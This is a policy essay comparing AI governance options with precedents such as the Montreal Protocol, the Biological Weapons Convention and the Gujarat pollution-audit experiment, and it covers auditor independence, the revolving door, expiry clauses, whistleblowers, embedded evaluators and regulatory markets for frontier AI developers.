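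Governments began negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages that would have required members to declare relevant laboratories, accept routine visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft that July, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and business secrets at risk. In December the United States also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never recovered.

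The American drug industry had lobbied against routine visits, which is some evidence of capture. But the government also had its own reasons to object. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects that inspectors might have asked about. The technical objection was serious too, since a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. Conflicting interests and the difficulty of telling these plants apart would probably have caused trouble even without lobbying.

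Companies sometimes accept inspections. The American chemical industry supported the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors into ordinary chemical plants. One reason was that the convention restricted trade in certain chemicals with non-members, so American companies would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out.

Rules on biology remain hard to extend. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that governments could require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA simply by clarifying existing obligations, but predicts that even this will be hard to agree on. As in biology, harmful and beneficial uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because the same model can help design a vaccine or a pathogen, and a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its chips are doing.

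### How the Montreal Protocol succeeded

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. Governments took 13 years to agree on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. Every country has since joined. The protocol has phased out 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *International regulation of ozone and climate under the Montreal Protocol*, by the campaign group EIA.

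The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions made it costly for countries to stay out. Members stopped buying the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members and later stopped selling to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape the restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits anyway. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances, held out at first but joined in 1992. The threat of restrictions was serious from the beginning because the protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it.

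Members had a motive to carry out this threat. Without the restrictions, CFC factories could have moved to non-members and undone the members' cuts.

**A fund for poorer countries** made joining affordable. China and India had objected to paying for a problem rich countries had caused. ClimaTalk's *What Did The Montreal Protocol Do?* notes that the members agreed in 1990 to cover developing countries' extra compliance costs, and that the fund started work in 1991. It began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined, which they soon did. Developing countries also got ten more years to meet the limits.

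Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers through "adjustments", which don't require a new treaty. They first try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limit normally binds every member six months after official notice, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which each country must ratify.

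The members used this power quickly. In 1990 they replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996. A consolidated edition of the treaty, *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), lists further adjustments as late as 2018. Cihon and his co-authors warn that central bodies tend to be slow, but the Montreal Protocol is an exception.

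But the protocol also addressed an unusually easy problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that joining would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of nearly $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had cut CFCs alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. In Barrett's terms, b was larger than c for the United States, so it had no reason to wait for other countries to act.

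Industry's interests helped as well. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes.

Scientists could also detect cheating. After 2012, scientists measuring the atmosphere noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising again. They traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

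### Which features carry over to AI

| Technology | How visible it is | Who has to cooperate | What restraint costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs | Mines and large plants, though countries can hide some of them | At first, mainly two governments | A decisive weapon with no substitute |
| Biological weapons | Very hard to tell from medical research | Any country with competent laboratories | Little for most countries, which had other weapons |
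| CFCs | Few factories, and scientists can measure the gas in the air | A few large producers, then every country with a growing market | Little, once substitutes existed |
| Frontier AI | Large data centres, but their work is hidden | A few developers and chip makers, mostly in or allied with the US and China | Little for testing, a great deal for a long halt |

AI's most encouraging similarity to CFCs is its small number of leading developers. An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier models, and Hoffman and colleagues found signs that treaties negotiated in smaller groups work better. This advantage shrinks if developers openly release the weights of dangerous models, because inspectors might then have to monitor every user.

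AI treaties could require countries to give up a little or a lot. Safety tests and incident reports are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, and a country benefits from them even if others do nothing. A long halt to AI development would be a much larger sacrifice, and no substitute offers the same economic and military advantages. A halt would therefore be more like the Baruch Plan, with each side afraid that the other would secretly continue.

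Restrictions on chip sales could serve the same purpose as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. A group of countries that controlled the supply could refuse to sell chips to any country that rejected inspections. The threat would work best against countries that can't make their own, and China is building its own chip industry. The United States has also restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so it has already used part of that threat for other purposes. Offering chips in return for inspections might work better, much as the ozone fund rewarded poorer countries for joining.

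No current international AI body has anything like the adjustment procedure, though it would suit computing thresholds that become outdated within a couple of years. Members could lower a threshold by vote, and the change would bind everyone within months. But the United States and China would probably each insist on a veto, and the rules would then change only as fast as the more reluctant of the two allowed.

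## Safeguards against failure and the evidence that they work

Most safeguards proposed for AI governance already exist in other fields, such as pollution control, banking and aviation, but researchers have rigorously tested only a few of them. The best test involved factories in western India that had to hire someone to measure their pollution.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

An outside audit should reduce information capture, because the regulator no longer has to take the company's word. But the auditor may also depend on the company. In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to file a yearly audit. Most bought the audit from private firms. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile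 plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. It recertified auditors every two years, could decertify dishonest ones, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. The audits were still so unreliable that the regulator barely read them.

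Duflo and colleagues worked with that regulator to test a different system on 473 plants, about half of which they selected at random for the new rules. They changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
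4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

At the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that only 41 percent did. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit, and the new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

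Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The estimate drops to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped, because a few very dirty plants affect it heavily. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because honest audits changed what plants did only where a serious penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where the excess was small.

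The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so a government that copied the system would have to find another source.

AI audits mostly follow the old Gujarat model, in which companies hire their own auditors. Illinois requires large developers to do this, and the FRONTIER Act would let them choose among licensed auditors. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's June 2026 proposals for legislation, would also have developers engage their own evaluators. Keith reports that Utah legislators are discussing how to prevent the resulting conflict of interest. The conflict may be worse in AI than in Gujarat, because an auditor that offends one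 of about five frontier developers could lose a fifth of its market.

A government could instead charge developers a levy, assign auditors at random and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. If each developer's yearly audit cost $5 million and the repeat tests another $1 million, the scheme would cost $30 million a year for five developers. At its May 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic alone took in that much in less than six hours.

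Measurement is a harder problem for AI audits than money. Two engineers sampling the same chimney can compare their results with a legal limit, but two teams testing the same AI model may disagree simply because they tried different prompts. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would then reward imitation more than accuracy. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argues that legislators first need to define what an AI audit would measure. He has an interest in delay, but the Gujarat results support him on this point.

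### A legal threat behind voluntary promises

Self-regulation tends to fail when companies face no consequences for ignoring their own rules. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police themselves. Those sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with poor records, where the public most needed self-regulation to work, were also less likely to follow through.

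Regulators choose whom to inspect, so the study is weaker evidence than an experiment. It still suggests that steady inspection does more good than an ultimatum. Anthropic made several promises to get its models back online in July 2026, and promises of that kind were less reliable in Short and Toffel's data.

The theory of responsive regulation explains how an agency can be friendly and threatening at once. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, start from an example by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a plant emits sulphur and an agency enforces the rules either flexibly or to the letter:

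| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant complies in good faith** | 100 tons removed, plant pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, plant pays $4 million |
| **Plant evades** | 50 tons removed, plant pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, plant pays $3 million |

The plant saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does, and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the plant does. If they deal with each other only once, they end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million. Both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

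If the agency and the plant deal with each other every year, the agency can be flexible until the plant cheats, then strict for as long as the cheating lasts. Cheating then saves the plant $1 million in the first year but costs it an extra $1 million in every later year. A plant that expects to deal with the agency for more than one further year is better off cooperating.

Ayres and Braithwaite use this logic to arrange an agency's responses in a pyramid. The agency begins with persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if the company resists, and can finally suspend or revoke its licence. They predict that an agency with a more drastic final penalty will need to use it less. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulators found a group, including the central bank, that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others.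 Ayres and Braithwaite also warn that companies may ignore a penalty too drastic for politicians to allow.

American AI governance has the top and bottom of such a pyramid but little in between. The federal government mostly relies on voluntary cooperation, but in June 2026 it went straight to export controls that took two models offline. California's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to deter a large developer. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines and temporary suspensions would fill much of the gap.

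### Public interest groups as a third party

The regular contact that makes cooperation possible also helps capture and corruption, because each side has time to find out what the other will tolerate. An agency can rotate its inspectors or limit their discretion, but this also damages the useful cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is "tripartism", which gives a public interest group three rights:

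- It sees all the information the regulator has.
- It takes part when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

Most Australian states had introduced a similar arrangement for workplace safety, in which elected union representatives could accompany inspectors, read their reports and take enforcement action if the inspector would not. Ayres and Braithwaite want several groups to compete for this role because a company might capture the group that holds it as well.

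Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for tripartism "purely theoretical". Braithwaite has since argued that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless some third party is involved, and he lists later studies that support responsive regulation in general. A critic replies in *Self-interest and responsive regulation* that the theory underrates the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence.

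Tripartism would be awkward to apply to frontier AI. A public interest group with all the regulator's information might learn how an unreleased model helps to make a weapon, so its staff would need security clearance. The group would also need money for experts. Developers already fund advocacy, as Anthropic did when it gave $40 million to Public First Action, so a developer could easily finance the group that is supposed to watch it.

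### Technical staff and the revolving door

Any of these systems needs a regulator that understands the technology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which the federal testing center, then called CAISI, would evaluate every frontier model before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline, so an understaffed center would let models through by being slow. The institute also suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

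The people best able to do this work can usually get better-paid jobs with developers. Officials who hope for such a job might go easy on the industry or work harder to impress it, and studies have found both effects.

American law bars senior federal officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave. The ban applies only above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. In *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) analysed the records of 22 million federal employees and found 33 agencies where unusually many people earned just under the threshold. They estimate that these officials gave up about $6,400 in pay to avoid the ban. Such agencies imposed fewer rules and less paperwork than others. When the ban first applied to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2014, lawyers above the threshold, who now had fewer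 outside options, increased their enforcement.

An earlier study of the same agency, *Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015), points the other way. It followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the prospect of a private job was associated with tougher enforcement, perhaps because the lawyers wanted to show their skill. The study also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and in cases where the defending law firm employed many former SEC lawyers. The watchdog group POGO objected in *Dangerous Liaisons* that an academic study playing down the problem had covered only a small part of the SEC's work and ignored decisions to drop investigations.

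Both results could be right. A lawyer can impress future employers by winning in open court, but outsiders don't see an official decide not to bring a case. If that explains the difference, AI testers who publish their methods and findings have more reason to be thorough than those who work in secret. Stopping the federal center from publishing could then make its staff easier to influence and leave the public less informed.

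The effect also varies between agencies. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes research consistent with capture at the patent office but not among former congressional officials. It also reports that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executives at America's 500 largest listed companies had worked in government, but only 128 of those 495 had moved within the same sector.

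Longer bans may achieve little. In a model that Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted to their data, extending the ban to two years reduced leniency by only 0.5 percent. Doubling the chance that a lenient official gets caught halved leniency, but reduced the supply of recruits by 4.1 percent. That is about one person at a center with 30 staff, though AI specialists might be quicker to leave because they have unusually good alternatives. Repeat tests like those used in Gujarat could help catch lenient officials.

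### Rules that expire or adapt

An expiry clause makes it less risky to act early, because a mistaken rule ends by itself. It can also force legislators to reconsider. In 2015, a surveillance power in the Patriot Act was about to expire, which led Congress to stop the National Security Agency from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

But expiry dates also help a rule's opponents. In 1994 Congress banned assault weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 without anyone having to repeal it. Opponents of a permanent law normally need 60 votes in the Senate to repeal it, while 41 are enough to block the renewal of an expiring one. An AI company that could never get a testing law repealed might well be able to block its renewal.

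Suppose a testing rule has a 70 percent chance of being worth $3 billion a year and a 30 percent chance of wasting $2 billion a year. If legislators would otherwise never repeal a wasteful rule, an expiry clause saves an expected $0.6 billion a year but puts an expected $2.1 billion a year of benefits at risk. The clause is worth having only if the chance that lobbyists block the renewal of a good rule is below about 29 percent.

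A review date is safer without an expiry date, because the rule stays in force if legislators do nothing. The review still gives everyone a chance to lobby, and reopening a law can weaken or strengthen it. When the EU reopened its AI Act in the 2026 omnibus, legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added a new ban.

Legislators can also delegate the details to an agency, as New York did when it let its regulator add reporting duties. The agency can then update the rules without a new vote, much as the Montreal Protocol can be adjusted without a new treaty. But the lobbying then moves to the agency, where the industry may be the only group still paying attention years later. A legislature could limit that risk by making the duty to test permanent and requiring the agency to review its thresholds every year and publish its reasons. The agency would need the power to lower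 thresholds as well as raise them.

### Whistleblowers and incident reports

An auditor can miss a problem that employees know about. At Boeing, some employees who represented the FAA knew that a test pilot had reacted too slowly to MCAS, but none of them told the agency.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can often collect a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed.

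These figures suggest that rewards matter as well as protection. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. Even 30 percent of its largest fine would be only $300,000, much less than a senior AI researcher could lose by damaging their career. In Utah, Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill, which would protect employees who disclose problems. One drawback of rewards is that they may encourage weak or malicious claims that a small agency has to investigate.

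A duty to report incidents puts the burden on the company instead. It fails if the company can decide that an event doesn't qualify, or if the regulator receives more reports than it can read. To encourage candour, the American aviation system lets pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. AI laws could offer similar leniency for near misses while still punishing companies that conceal serious harm. Pilots have sent in more than two million reports, though the total does not show how many accidents the system has prevented.

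### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, could see training runs and internal discussions that an annual auditor would miss. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators voluntarily, so either company could end the arrangement.

The closest precedent is in banking, where American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its examiners had often been too deferential to them. Daily contact may produce cultural capture even when nobody intends it. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, as would having the regulator choose and pay them and letting them report to it without the company's permission.

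Embedded evaluators are one of five principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026:

| Principle | Closest evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | The chemical industry's codes, under which companies graded themselves | Nobody checks the company's assessment |
| Testing and auditing | The Gujarat experiment | The developer picks and pays the auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Examiners stationed in banks | The evaluators come to think like the company |
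| Speed limits on AI that improves itself | No close precedent | The work happens in private and is hard to measure |
| Pacing the frontier | Arms control treaties | Developers in other countries carry on |

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines the last principle as moderating when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability.

The head of a regulated company wrote these principles, so they deserve the same suspicion as any other lobbying. Speed limits could preserve the lead of whichever companies are ahead when the limits begin, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Heavy testing duties would also cost Anthropic a smaller share of its revenue than a newcomer's. The principles may still be good, and some would clearly constrain Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that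 Amodei wrote in June 2026 that governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. Two days after that report, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models offline, and the company disputed the evidence. Anthropic could consistently want governments to have the power to block models and object to how such a power was used, but a law would have to specify what evidence is enough.

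### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more radical system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set safety targets and license private regulators to meet them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better ways to reach the targets. A regulator whose clients kept missing the targets would lose its licence.

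Hadfield and Clark hope private regulators would deal with lag, because they could pay industry salaries and change their methods without waiting for a legislature. The government would also need to supervise only a few regulators. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organisations resemble part of this plan.

However, companies may shop for the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies, which mostly take their fees from the companies they rate, already have this problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing a licence to deter regulators from being too lenient, so the government must be able to recognise a bad regulator.

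When disasters are rare, the government may not be able to tell from results alone whether a regulator is meeting its target. Suppose the target is at most a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe per developer, and a careless regulator allows 5 percent. If it oversees five developers for four years, there is a 36 percent chance that no catastrophe occurs. For a regulator that met the target, the chance would be 82 percent. The government would therefore have to judge regulators by their testing as well as by results, which would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

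Safeguards can also fail because of how regulators are paid. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled regulatory markets in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) and found that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because companies learn to behave just well enough to avoid being caught and regulators then have little reason to improve their methods. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money if the government finds a danger they should have detected. For that check, someone would have to repeat a sample of the tests, as in Gujarat.
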